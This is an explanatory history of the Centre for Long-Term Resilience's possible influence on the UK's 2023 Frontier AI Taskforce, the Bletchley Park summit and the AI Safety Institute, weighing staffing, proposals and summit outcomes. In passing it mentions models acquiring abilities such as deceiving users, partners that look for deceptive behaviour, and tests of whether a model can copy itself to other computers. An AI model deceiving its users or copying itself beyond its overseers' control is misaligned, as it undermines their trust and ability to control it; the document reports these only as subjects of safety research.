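# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the UK's frontier AI institutions: the 2023 Taskforce, the Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute

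## CLTR, the three UK bodies, and what would count as influence

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is an independent think tank in London. It advises governments, mainly the British one, on what it calls extreme risks, meaning events that could do damage worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic or a major failure of advanced AI. Within about seven months in 2023, the British government set up a research team called the Frontier AI Taskforce, held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and turned the Taskforce into a lasting body, the AI Safety Institute. CLTR was already advising officials on AI by then, but it is unclear whether the government acted partly because of CLTR or would have done much the same without it.

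### A small think tank

Accounts of CLTR's founding give dates from 2019 to 2021, but the company record settles most of the disagreement. CLTR's legal entity, Alpenglow Group Limited, was incorporated on 11 November 2019, according to Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a commercial copy of the official filings. Angus Mercer became a director the same day, according to Companies House's *ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED*, an entry in the UK's official company register. Sophie Dannreuther, the other co-founder, joined the board on 18 December 2020. The think tank was also first called Alpenglow. By June 2021 an editor had recorded this as its old name on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism.

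So CLTR was founded in 2019, and the later dates probably reflect Dannreuther's arrival on the board or the change of name. CLTR's undated *About* page adds to the confusion by placing the founding "five years ago".

Both founders had worked in government. Mercer trained as a lawyer, worked in the senior management of a public affairs consultancy, and then became head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, according to *Angus Mercer*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Dannreuther had worked across seven government departments, including the same one as Mercer, according to CSER's *Sophie Dannreuther*. The early board included researchers, among them Jade Leung, who was a director from March 2020 to December 2022 and left four months before the government announced the Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair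 of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced Leung's latest post at the institute in September 2026.

CLTR was tiny when ministers began to act on AI. Its two founders ran it alone until early 2022. CLTR then named Jess Whittlestone as head of AI policy and Gabriella Overödder as operations manager in *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*, and planned to reach six people by that summer. In August 2023, Founders Pledge's donor recommendation, *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, put the team at nine and mentioned a plan for fifteen by 2025. The company's accounts show eight employees for the year to November 2023 and fifteen for the year after. British company accounts normally give an average over the year, which would explain why they show eight rather than nine. Cash in the bank rose by £1.08 million in that second year, to £3.84 million.

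CLTR advertised for two biosecurity policy managers and a more senior biosecurity post in January 2026, and for two operations staff that June, so the team is probably larger than fifteen today. But in the spring of 2023, AI was one of its three subjects, and only a handful of people can have been working on it.

Those three subjects are AI, biosecurity, and how governments manage extreme risks in general. On AI, CLTR's concerns range from accidents in critical infrastructure to the gradual handover of important decisions to machines. CLTR leaves nuclear war and extreme climate change to others. The third subject may have become less prominent. In its June 2026 job advertisement, *Operations Associate*, CLTR described its mission as resilience to extreme AI and biological risks, and named a policy unit for each.

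Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Biosecurity Policy Manager*, a January 2026 job advertisement, gives the clearest picture of what staff do. About 60 per cent of the job is developing policy through literature reviews, research, conversations with outside experts, workshops and roundtables. Another 25 per cent is dealing with government. The post-holder leads meetings with senior officials, comments on government plans, introduces experts to officials, and writes analysis when officials ask for it. Applicants must be able to keep confidences. The job is in biosecurity, but EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* lists much the same methods for the whole organisation. It adds that CLTR "red-teams" policy decisions, looking for weak points as an opponent would, and helps to place experts inside government.

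CLTR staff have also worked in public, giving evidence to a parliamentary committee and writing for the *Financial Times*. Mercer and Dannreuther co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, with nine others. But much of CLTR's advice is private, so outsiders trying to trace its effects have to rely on published material.

### What the government set up

The Taskforce, the summit and the institute overlap in time, and two of them have changed their names. The Taskforce dates below come from a trade news report, UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands*, and from the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT housed the Taskforce and then the institute.

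| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million |
| June 2023 | Sunak confirms that Britain will host a global AI safety summit in the autumn |
| September 2023 | The government renames the team the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 1 and 2 November 2023 | The AI Safety Summit meets at Bletchley Park |
| November 2023 | The government launches the AI Safety Institute at the summit; the Taskforce becomes the institute |
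| February 2025 | The government renames it the AI Security Institute |

The Taskforce, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, advised ministers on the risks and opportunities of frontier AI, the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Its three jobs were to research and test the safety of these models, find uses for AI in public services, and strengthen the UK's own AI capabilities. It had no legal powers. It could examine companies' models because the leading companies had promised it "priority access", but that promise was not legally binding.

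The summit was a two-day meeting meant to start international cooperation on identifying and reducing the risks of advanced AI. Nothing agreed there was legally binding.

The institute took over the Taskforce's safety research, while the other two jobs stayed with policy teams in DSIT. Its stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. In practice that meant testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. According to its founding paper, the institute "is not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Companies share information with it voluntarily. The access promised to the Taskforce did not carry over automatically, and DSIT wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the institute.

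The AI Security Institute has since grown far bigger than any think tank in this field. By November 2026, according to its *About* page, it had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. An undated government job advertisement for the AI Safety Institute, *Deputy Director Talent Operations*, put the whole staff at around 250. There is now political debate over whether an institute without a regulator's powers is enough. In October 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

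Names used in 2026 can mislead readers about the earlier events. The Leung announcement refers to an "AI Taskforce", a newer body unrelated to the 2023 Taskforce. The institute still describes itself as part of DSIT, but the AI minister's October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), appeared under the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. DSIT is the right name for the department in 2023 to 2025.

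Because these bodies had no legal powers, ministers could set them up without an Act of Parliament. There was therefore no bill, and so no amendments, committee hearings or votes in which to look for CLTR's wording. Ministers and a fairly small circle of officials could decide quickly and mostly in private. This probably made it easier for a well-connected adviser to influence them, but it also made any such influence harder to prove.

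### Five kinds of evidence

An adviser's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the advice. Nobody can observe a 2023 without CLTR, so the comparison has to rest on indirect evidence, some of which is much stronger than the rest.

The weakest evidence of influence is resemblance, where CLTR recommended something and the government later did something similar. Suppose three charities each write to a ministry asking for a national flood-forecasting office, and a year later the ministry opens one. Suppose also that the minister had more or less decided already, after a bad winter, so that the office had a 90 per cent chance of opening with all three letters and an 88 per cent chance with any two. Each letter then added only two percentage points, although all three charities could truthfully say that the ministry did what they had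 asked.

In a variant of the same made-up case, any one letter would have been enough to get the office created, and without letters the ministry would have done nothing. Removing any single charity then changes nothing, so each one's counterfactual influence is zero, even though the three together caused the office to exist. When several groups with similar views press for the same thing, it can make more sense to ask what they achieved jointly than to divide the credit.

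A recommendation is stronger evidence of influence if it was specific and came before the policy. A call to take AI risk seriously would match almost any government action on AI, while a call for a team of a stated size, in a named department, with a stated kind of access to companies' models, would rarely match one by chance. Even then, a publication date shows only who published an idea first, and someone else may have had it earlier or taken it to the minister. CLTR's influence is hard to isolate because it does not claim to work alone. It says it tries to reflect "the experience, ideas and values of everyone working in the field", and *Future Proof* was written mostly by people who were not CLTR founders or staff at the time. A proposal published under CLTR's name may have come just as much from a university group in Oxford or Cambridge.

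Access also matters, because advice can't have influenced decision-makers it never reached. A meeting with the right official at the right time is therefore stronger evidence of influence than a report on a website. British departments publish the outside meetings of ministers and their most senior civil servants, but not those of most officials, who do much of the drafting. Even when there was access, it can be unclear who influenced whom. CLTR writes analysis at officials' request and comments on government plans, so if a CLTR paper matches a later policy, the official who requested the paper may have had the policy in mind first. Similarly, a former CLTR board member in government may listen to CLTR, or may already have held the same views.

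Credit from the officials who made the decision is better still, since they know what options were considered. A general thank-you in a foreword shows little, because it is easy to give and a department may thank dozens of groups. If an official with no reason to flatter CLTR names a particular change that followed from its advice, that is real evidence. Credit from others is weaker. Founders Pledge told donors that CLTR had "a proven track record of influencing UK policy", and cited the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy and the 2023 biosecurity strategy among other cases. That may well be right, but Founders Pledge was explaining why CLTR deserves money, and confirmation from the ministries themselves would be better evidence. Silence from officials is only weak evidence against influence, given how much of CLTR's work is confidential.

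The strongest evidence of CLTR's influence would rule out the other likely causes, of which there were many in 2023. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, opened the AI Safety Institute's founding paper by calling the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". That shock might have led the government to create a taskforce even if the UK had no think tanks. AI companies, academics and other policy groups also had ministers' attention, and the prime minister may have wanted the UK to lead the world on AI for his own reasons.

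No one can completely rule out all of these explanations, but researchers can narrow them down. They can look for policy details that only CLTR requested, or compare drafts from before and after its advice. It also helps to know which of CLTR's requests the government turned down. If ministers took up only the ones that more powerful advocates also supported, CLTR's own contribution was probably small. Advice can also change the date, budget or design of a policy that was coming anyway. For a think tank of nine people, that is a more likely kind of influence than having brought about the Taskforce, the summit or the institute.

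## The Frontier AI Taskforce: CLTR's earlier proposals and the people who built it

### What CLTR asked for in 2022

In June 2022 Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, launched the Future of Compute Review, as a UK Government news story announced. The review was meant to work out how much computing power, or "compute", Britain needed and how to supply it. AI developers need huge amounts of compute to train their most capable models. CLTR gave its own answer to the review's question that August.

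Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy, wrote the evidence with Shahar Avin of CSER, Katherine Collins of a Cambridge research laboratory, and Jack Clark and Jared Mueller of the AI company Anthropic. *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022) made two recommendations. The first was to give universities more compute, especially for research on AI safety and on beneficial uses of AI. Companies had far more compute than academics, so companies' interests shaped which systems got built, and few outsiders could check the results. The submission also suggested letting academics use finished models through an API, which lets outsiders send a model questions without holding a copy of it.

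The second recommendation was for the government to explore monitoring and governing how developers use compute. Compute is easy to count, unlike talent, data and algorithms, and it comes from few suppliers, so officials could use it to find the projects most likely to be dangerous. *Future of compute review* proposed tiers of oversight based on how much compute a project used.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an independent non-profit in Oxford, had sent the review a similar paper three days before CLTR sent its own. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, also wanted support for academic AI research, more scrutiny of powerful models from outside the companies, and extra checks on the heaviest users of any public computing fund. They were less sure than CLTR that academics needed compute specifically, and asked whether money to spend as they saw fit might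 be better.

The review published its report on 6 March 2023, according to the UK Government's *Future of Compute Review* (2022) page. It backed an AI Research Resource, a public pool of computing power for researchers, but left out CLTR's second idea. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues welcomed the resource but called the omission "a significant missed opportunity". They complained that the review had given the new risks of compute-heavy AI one short paragraph and no practical recommendations. The co-authors this time came from CSER, GovAI and OpenAI.

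They proposed that companies report any training run above a very high threshold, perhaps starting with a voluntary pilot and possibly moving to licences later. Firms that rent out computing power would check who their largest AI customers were, much as banks check theirs. Researchers who wanted a lot of public compute would have to show they were using it responsibly, and the Research Resource would offer both hardware and API access to companies' models.

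CLTR's *Our Work* lists a set of AI policy proposals dated 22 September 2022, but gives only the title, so the proposals can't be compared with the Taskforce. Four days later CLTR responded to the government's plans for regulating AI. In November Whittlestone co-wrote evidence to a House of Commons inquiry. CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* summarises its three recommendations: that regulators have a wider network of bodies behind them to provide expertise and spot gaps in the rules, that the government consider broader regulation that anticipates extreme risks, and that Britain work with other countries on shared risks.

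The table sets the requests that most resemble the Taskforce's work, and the one on monitoring compute, beside what happened in 2023.

| Request from CLTR and its co-authors | What followed in 2023 | Others with similar views |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise to support AI regulators | The Taskforce hired AI researchers into DSIT | The Alan Turing Institute, which had warned of a lack of AI expertise |
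| Compute for academics | The government set up the AI Research Resource, with the Taskforce's support | GovAI, and the government's own review |
| Outside scrutiny of advanced models | Companies promised the Taskforce access to their models | GovAI |
| Monitoring of compute used for AI | The compute review made no recommendation on it | GovAI in part, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |

These are loose matches. CLTR wanted experts to help regulators find gaps in the rules, while the Taskforce hired researchers to test models. CLTR wanted academics to be able to examine companies' systems, but the companies promised to give a government team access. In CLTR's summary, none of the recommendations was for a research team inside a ministry. CLTR also had the most success with its least distinctive request, for more compute, which it made when the government was already reviewing the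 country's computing needs. The government did not take up its more unusual request for monitoring.

Timing counts in CLTR's favour, though. It wrote its 2022 papers before most politicians had heard of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of that November. When ministers suddenly wanted ideas about advanced AI in early 2023, CLTR already had some, along with a record of taking the subject seriously, which may have made officials more willing to listen.

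The Tony Blair Institute, another think tank, made a proposal that more closely matches one feature of the Taskforce. It urged the government to have the Taskforce report directly to the prime minister, and by September 2023 the Taskforce's chair was reporting jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Ministers may have planned this before the institute proposed it, so even this match proves little about its influence.

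### Who gets the credit

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman 2025), a history of British AI policy written at GovAI, quotes the government's original aim for the Taskforce as "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption" of reliable models. Ministers mainly wanted Britain to have its own AI and to use it widely, rather than to work on safety. They borrowed the operating model from the COVID-19 vaccine taskforce, which they regarded as a success. The government had also just published a white paper in which it called new rules for these models "premature".

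The Taskforce's emphasis changed within about two months. In May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Sunak, by then prime minister, and discussed the danger AI might pose to human survival. In June the government turned the Taskforce towards safety and appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth had signed an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and had written that "we are not powerless" to slow the race to build them.

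The period that matters most for CLTR's influence on the Taskforce is therefore April to June 2023. For those months, Ritchie and colleagues describe open letters from AI researchers, the company heads' meeting with Sunak, and the prime minister's extensive connections in Silicon Valley. They mention CLTR only later in their history, quoting its 2024 warning against regulating too slowly. They are very unlikely to have overlooked CLTR, because one of the three, Markus Anderljung, had co-written the 2023 compute response with Whittlestone. But their chapter covers more than a century, mostly from public documents, and could easily omit a private briefing to an official.

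People inside the Taskforce have given much of the credit to one official, Nitarshan Rajkumar. He was the only AI researcher working for DSIT when Hogarth arrived in June 2023, as Hogarth recalled in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Rajkumar had paused a PhD to join the department, and advised Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, on AI policy. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) credited Donelan with recruiting him and said he had "materially influenced" much of the government's investment in AI safety.

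UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* reported that when Rajkumar left government, he listed the institute, the summit and the AI Research Resource among the things he had helped to create. Hogarth replied that Rajkumar had done "an extraordinary amount" to make the institute happen. Matt Clifford, the investor who represented the prime minister in preparing the summit, said that few people deserved more credit. None of the three mentioned CLTR, but farewell messages are weak evidence of whether an outside adviser contributed.

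Sources differ slightly on when Rajkumar started. Hogarth dated his arrival at DSIT to April 2023, while UKTN wrote that he had advised the department and its predecessor for two years. DSIT was created only in February 2023, so he may have started at the predecessor and then moved. If so, he could have been in government when CLTR was publishing its 2022 papers and could plausibly have read them, though this isn't evidence that he did.

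Hogarth, Clifford and Rajkumar were not career civil servants, so the Taskforce also needed someone who knew how to get things done in Whitehall. It brought in Ollie Ilott as director from Downing Street, where Ilott had run the prime minister's domestic private office. This gave the Taskforce a direct connection to Sunak's staff, so it did not need a think tank as an intermediary.

### Advisers, partners and secondees

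CLTR does not appear in either of the Taskforce's two progress reports. The first, from September 2023, named seven initial members of an advisory board, with Clifford as vice-chair:

- Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems doing what people intend.
- Three worked in national security: Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security.
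- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

The Taskforce recruited Yarin Gal of Oxford as research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan its research. Other recruits had worked at companies such as DeepMind and Microsoft, or at American safety groups. Hogarth measured progress by adding up the team's years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three years in June, all of them Rajkumar's, to 50 in early September and 150 at the end of October. The June figure shows how little expertise DSIT had at the start, though the measure is odd because a team can double its total by hiring one veteran.

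By its second progress report that October, the Taskforce had eleven partner organisations (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Nine had been announced earlier: ARC Evals, Advai, the Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, RAND, Redwood Research and Trail of Bits. The two new partners were Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and OpenMined, which builds tools that give researchers controlled access to models. The only people either report describes as joining on secondment are Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, who came to help design tests of AI's effects on society.

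Most of these partners did technical work that CLTR does not do, such as testing whether a model can copy itself to other computers, so CLTR's absence is less significant than it may look. It still matters somewhat, because the Center for AI Safety's job was partly to help the Taskforce reach the wider scientific community, and CLTR could have done something similar. The two reports make it unlikely that CLTR had a formal, public role in the Taskforce. They don't show how much it advised the policy officials around the Taskforce, because Hogarth was writing about hiring and research.

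### Staff moves between CLTR and government

Public documents confirm only a few moves between CLTR and government. Two were by its founders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who worked as officials before starting CLTR. They learned how government works and presumably made contacts there, but that was years before the Taskforce.

Jade Leung made the most important move in the other direction, though not straight from CLTR. She joined the Taskforce from OpenAI in October 2023, ten months after leaving CLTR's board. In 2024 she became the institute's chief technology officer, which is one of the most influential technical jobs in the British government. GovAI's *Team* page also lists her as AI adviser to the prime minister, in addition to the vice-chair post of September 2026.

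It is hard to treat this as CLTR placing someone in government. Leung had also co-founded GovAI and led OpenAI's work on the governance of very advanced AI. When Hogarth introduced her in the second progress report, he described the OpenAI job and recommended her doctoral thesis but did not mention CLTR. She also arrived about four months after ministers turned the Taskforce towards safety, too late to have argued for that change from inside the team. Her link with CLTR is more relevant to what the institute did afterwards.

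Whittlestone advised government officials but, as far as public records show, did not become one. According to CLTR, she had given expert advice to two government bodies, the Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, before joining CLTR in March 2022. Her Centre for Science and Policy biography, *Dr Jess Whittlestone*, lists research posts at Cambridge and her job at CLTR, but no government post. In a profile shortly before the Bletchley summit, TIME reported that she spent much of her time advising British officials on the technical details behind AI policy. By November 2026 she was a senior adviser at CLTR.

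The TIME profile is the best evidence that CLTR had access to officials in 2023, and it comes from a news magazine, not CLTR or a donor. But it names neither the officials nor any decision they changed. It also describes the months before the summit, when the Taskforce already had its chair, money and focus on safety.

Three other people with links to CLTR have no confirmed government job or secondment. Hamish Hobbs was its director of AI policy in November 2026, according to GovAI, which lists no government role for him. Nikhil Mulani and Avin helped to write *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for policymakers that CLTR produced with CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Avin was still at CSER in February 2024, according to a paper on compute (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). These documents also don't confirm a secondment in either direction for anyone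 else. Civil servants below the most senior grades often change jobs without any announcement, so some moves may have left no public trace.

### The Citizens' investigation

In October 2023 The Citizens, a non-profit group of journalists that investigates technology and democracy, examined outside influence on the Taskforce and published its findings in Byline Times as *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. The group alleged that people close to large AI companies and followers of effective altruism had too much influence. Effective altruism is a philosophical and charitable movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and some of its donors fund work on AI risk. The Citizens argued that these connections explained why the government was concentrating on distant catastrophes instead of harms that AI was already causing.

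The article examined four people:

- **Matt Clifford.** Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Entrepreneur First, the company Clifford co-founded.
- **Yoshua Bengio.** Google had given his research institute, Mila, $10 million in three grants since 2016.
- **David Krueger.** By the journalists' count he had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism.
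- **Paul Christiano.** He had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, when it gave OpenAI $30 million.

In a longer report, The Citizens breaks Krueger's total into five grants, the largest being $1 million from Open Philanthropy. It also calls Christiano an "integral part" of the Taskforce, whereas the government had announced him as a member of the Taskforce's advisory board. The investigation found that several advisers had financial or professional ties worth declaring, but it did not identify a Taskforce decision that those ties changed. Such ties were common among the few people who knew frontier AI well in 2023.

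In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce had promised that all appointments would follow DSIT's normal conflicts-of-interest policy and the civil service's usual rules on taking outside jobs afterwards. A press release of 18 October added that Hogarth and DSIT were responsible for identifying and dealing with any conflict involving the chair. DSIT did not reply when the journalists asked what the policy meant in practice, or whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Without seeing the declarations, readers could not check whether the policy was being enforced.

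Neither version of the investigation names CLTR. Since The Citizens was looking for effective altruist influence on the Taskforce, this is some evidence that CLTR had no visible place in it. CLTR did have a link to the movement through Gabriella Overödder, one of its first two hires, who had previously run Effective Altruism Sweden. It could also still have influenced officials, because the journalists were examining people with announced roles and would probably have missed an adviser who worked through private meetings and unpublished briefings.

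## The Bletchley Park summit: what CLTR asked for and what was agreed

### The August 2023 briefing paper

CLTR's main published advice before the summit was *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, the guide it wrote with CETaS in August 2023. Whittlestone and her four co-authors thought Britain was "inadequately resilient" to the risks of AI, which they sorted by the stage at which each first arises.

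During design, training and testing, a developer may use people's private data, leave the model open to theft, or end up with a model that has dangerous abilities, such as deceiving its users. After release, the system can fail in a hospital or on the roads, and criminals can misuse it. Over the longer term, AI can do harm even when no system fails or is misused, for instance if jobs disappear or a few companies gather most of the wealth and power. The co-authors wanted governments to step in as early as possible. They argued for some measures aimed at developers before release, because a flaw in a general-purpose model can carry over into many products that rely on it.

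They made nine recommendations under three goals:

| Goal | What policymakers should do |
|---|---|
| Visibility and understanding | Get developers to report more to regulators; collect and share analysis of AI incidents; measure trends such as job losses |
| Best practice | Promote training methods that protect privacy; develop impact assessments before release and monitoring afterwards; coordinate the watermarking of AI-generated content |
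| Incentives and enforcement | Invest in services that check AI systems; set "red lines" against autonomous agents in critical infrastructure; explore licensing, registration and liability for developers |

The last of these was cautious. Whittlestone and her colleagues expected that a licensing scheme could take many years, and suggested registration as a first step. The government would only record who was training the most advanced language models and whether using those models might break export controls or other laws.

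Most of the nine were about British policy, so the summit is not a fair test of them all. In the paper's only direct request about the summit, CETaS and CLTR asked the government to bring together experts from universities, civil society and business around the world, along with members of communities that AI was already harming.

Much of their chapter on global policy bears on what governments could do at the summit, though it does not mention the event. The co-authors wanted international talks to include countries outside the usual group of rich democracies, and researchers who did not work for AI companies. They admitted that wider membership would slow the talks down. They also suggested a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, and minimum global standards for high-risk uses of AI. Their most ambitious idea was international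 institutions that could penalise a national government.

### Whittlestone's interview and the biological weapons report

Whittlestone was more direct when she spoke to TIME in September 2023. That July, the White House had obtained voluntary promises of responsible development from AI companies. She called these a good starting point but hoped countries and companies would go further at Bletchley, towards real oversight, "not just relying on pinky promises from companies". She had also encouraged British officials to involve AI ethics experts around the summit.

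Her other worry was the amount of attention now going to extreme risks, the focus of her own think tank. She told TIME she was "almost worrying that that's gone too far". She thought British policymakers were neglecting inequality, disinformation, damage to democracy and the concentration of power. She did not think they had to choose between present harms and future catastrophes, because people worried about either had reason to want more scrutiny of technology companies.

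On 18 October, two weeks before the summit, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a report by Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose on how AI might help someone develop biological weapons. The subject was already on the summit's agenda, and the first roundtable concluded that the latest models made such attacks slightly easier for less skilled people. In March 2024 CLTR published a paper on how the UK government should deal with AI-enabled biological tools, which are specialised models for biology. That spring it also recommended risk assessments over evaluations for these tools. The governments at Bletchley had relied mainly on evaluations, though for general-purpose models, and CLTR's advice on biological tools came too late to affect what they agreed.

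### CLTR's part in the summit

CLTR was one of 46 academic and civil society bodies on the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees. Invitations were selective, as only about 150 people took part. Whittlestone was a delegate, according to *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023). Perrigo asked her about open-source models, which anyone can download and change. She said people in her sessions had largely agreed on the need to move beyond a simple choice between open and closed models, but still disagreed about what to do instead.

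There is no sign that CLTR had a bigger role. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) roundtable summaries list eight chairs from governments, universities and other non-profits on the first day, and British ministers as chairs on the second. The summaries name only the chairs, so readers cannot trace a particular point to a CLTR speaker.

CLTR is also missing from the published record of the preparations. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists six partners for the consultation events, including the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. The government also held roundtables with think tanks but did not name them. Eight experts reviewed *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, the government's discussion paper for the summit. They included two members of the Taskforce's advisory board, Bengio and Christiano, but not Whittlestone.

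Two days before the summit, Donelan praised the talent that the Taskforce had brought in and named CLTR and the Ada Lovelace Institute as two of the civil society groups it came from (*Science and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan's speech at Guildhall*). Because she was the minister in charge, her statement makes it more likely that CLTR people helped the Taskforce, even though its progress reports do not mention them. But she did not name anyone, and may have meant a secondee, an informal adviser, or Jade Leung, the former CLTR board member who had just joined the Taskforce.

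### What the governments and companies agreed

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised short-term and longer-term risks, said the developers of powerful AI had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks.

A smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies agreed on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments planned to develop their own ability to test models before and after release, and to share results with other countries where this was safe. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. China, India and the African countries at the summit were not part of this agreement.

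It is unclear how much the testing agreement added. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised Britain early or priority access to their models in June. As Perrigo reported, Sunak did not explain how the new promise differed. He also did not say whether governments would get the models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or could only send the models questions.

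The countries also backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Bengio would chair the writing group, advised by a panel of experts nominated by the participating countries. The UK AI Security Institute announced the first edition, which involved 30 countries, in May 2024. CLTR sent comments on it.

Delegates discussed stronger measures but put them off until later summits in South Korea and France. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several participants expected that voluntary commitments would need a legal basis "in due course". Some suggested that developers should have to prove certain models safe before releasing them, and that governments should test models while companies were still training them.

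Other groups had made similar requests. GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* suggested outcomes including a shared statement on extreme risks and the beginnings of new international institutions. In September, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, proposed a declaration on AI safety. PoliticsHome (2024) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, wanted legislation to follow the summit.

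The table covers CLTR's requests of the summit and the wider proposals that governments could have taken up there.

| What CLTR wanted | What happened at Bletchley | Result | Who else wanted something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics experts involved | The Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League were on the guest list | Met | AI ethics researchers |
| Varied experts from around the world | About three-quarters of the academic and civil society bodies were British or American | Partly met | REAL ML, a non-profit at the summit |
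| People whom AI already harms | Ministers met community groups beforehand, but no trade union was on the guest list | Partly met | The roundtable on AI in society |
| Countries beyond the rich democracies | China, India, Kenya and others signed the Declaration but did not join the testing agreement | Partly met | GovAI, in its discussion of China |
| A body like the climate panel | Countries backed a report, with no permanent organisation behind it | Partly met | GovAI, and people the government consulted |
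| Independent checks before and after release | Governments and companies agreed on testing, without legal force | Partly met | Google DeepMind |
| More attention to inequality and disinformation | Roundtables covered both, but frontier AI remained the main subject | Partly met | The United States and the AI Now Institute |
| Coordinated watermarking | Ministers discussed deepfakes and set up no scheme | Not met | The United States |
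| Licensing, registration or liability | Licensing was on one roundtable's agenda, but is absent from its summary | Not met | The United States, on reporting |
| Commitments stronger than voluntary ones | The testing agreement was voluntary as well | Not met | The Ada Lovelace Institute and some delegates |

CLTR had the most success with its requests on invitations, discussion and research, which required little of the government, and the least with those that would have obliged companies to act. In the compute review earlier that year, the government had similarly accepted the case for more computing power but left out the monitoring.

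CLTR had suggested in March that Britain make companies report very large training runs. The United States came closer to this than Britain did. Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to notify the government when they trained potentially dangerous models and to share the results of safety tests. British ministers still chose a voluntary approach.

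The testing agreement at least partly granted one of CLTR's requests, but it is weak evidence of CLTR's influence because the idea was already widely shared. Google DeepMind had proposed tests for dangerous abilities in May, and the August paper cited that proposal. Jess Whittlestone was a GovAI affiliate and had co-written papers on testing models for extreme risks and on regulating frontier AI, according to GovAI's page *Jess Whittlestone*. She helped to develop the idea, but so did many others, including people at the companies that ministers were already meeting.

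The science report is a slightly better match, since CLTR and CETaS had suggested something like the climate panel three months earlier. But people at the government's consultation events also wanted a single assessment of the evidence, and thought Britain was well placed to lead it.

If CLTR influenced the summit, it most plausibly did so through the guest list. Whittlestone made a specific request directly to officials before the government published the list, and the government then invited the kind of people she had in mind. The list was also a detail of a summit that was going ahead anyway, so a small adviser could plausibly have changed it. But the Ada Lovelace Institute would probably have got an invitation without CLTR's help, because it was well known in London and, by Donelan's account, people from it were already helping the Taskforce.

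### The criticism that the summit was too narrow

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute complained that the organisers had effectively ignored years of work on AI ethics by concentrating on frontier AI, terrorism and long-term existential risks. In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a 'historic moment' or largely symbolic* (2024), he asked why the government was so reluctant to regulate harms that researchers already understood. Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, told Perrigo that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". Vidushi Marda of REAL ML attended but still found most of the important decisions opaque. Companies had a large presence. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry bodies on the guest list, half of them based in the United States.

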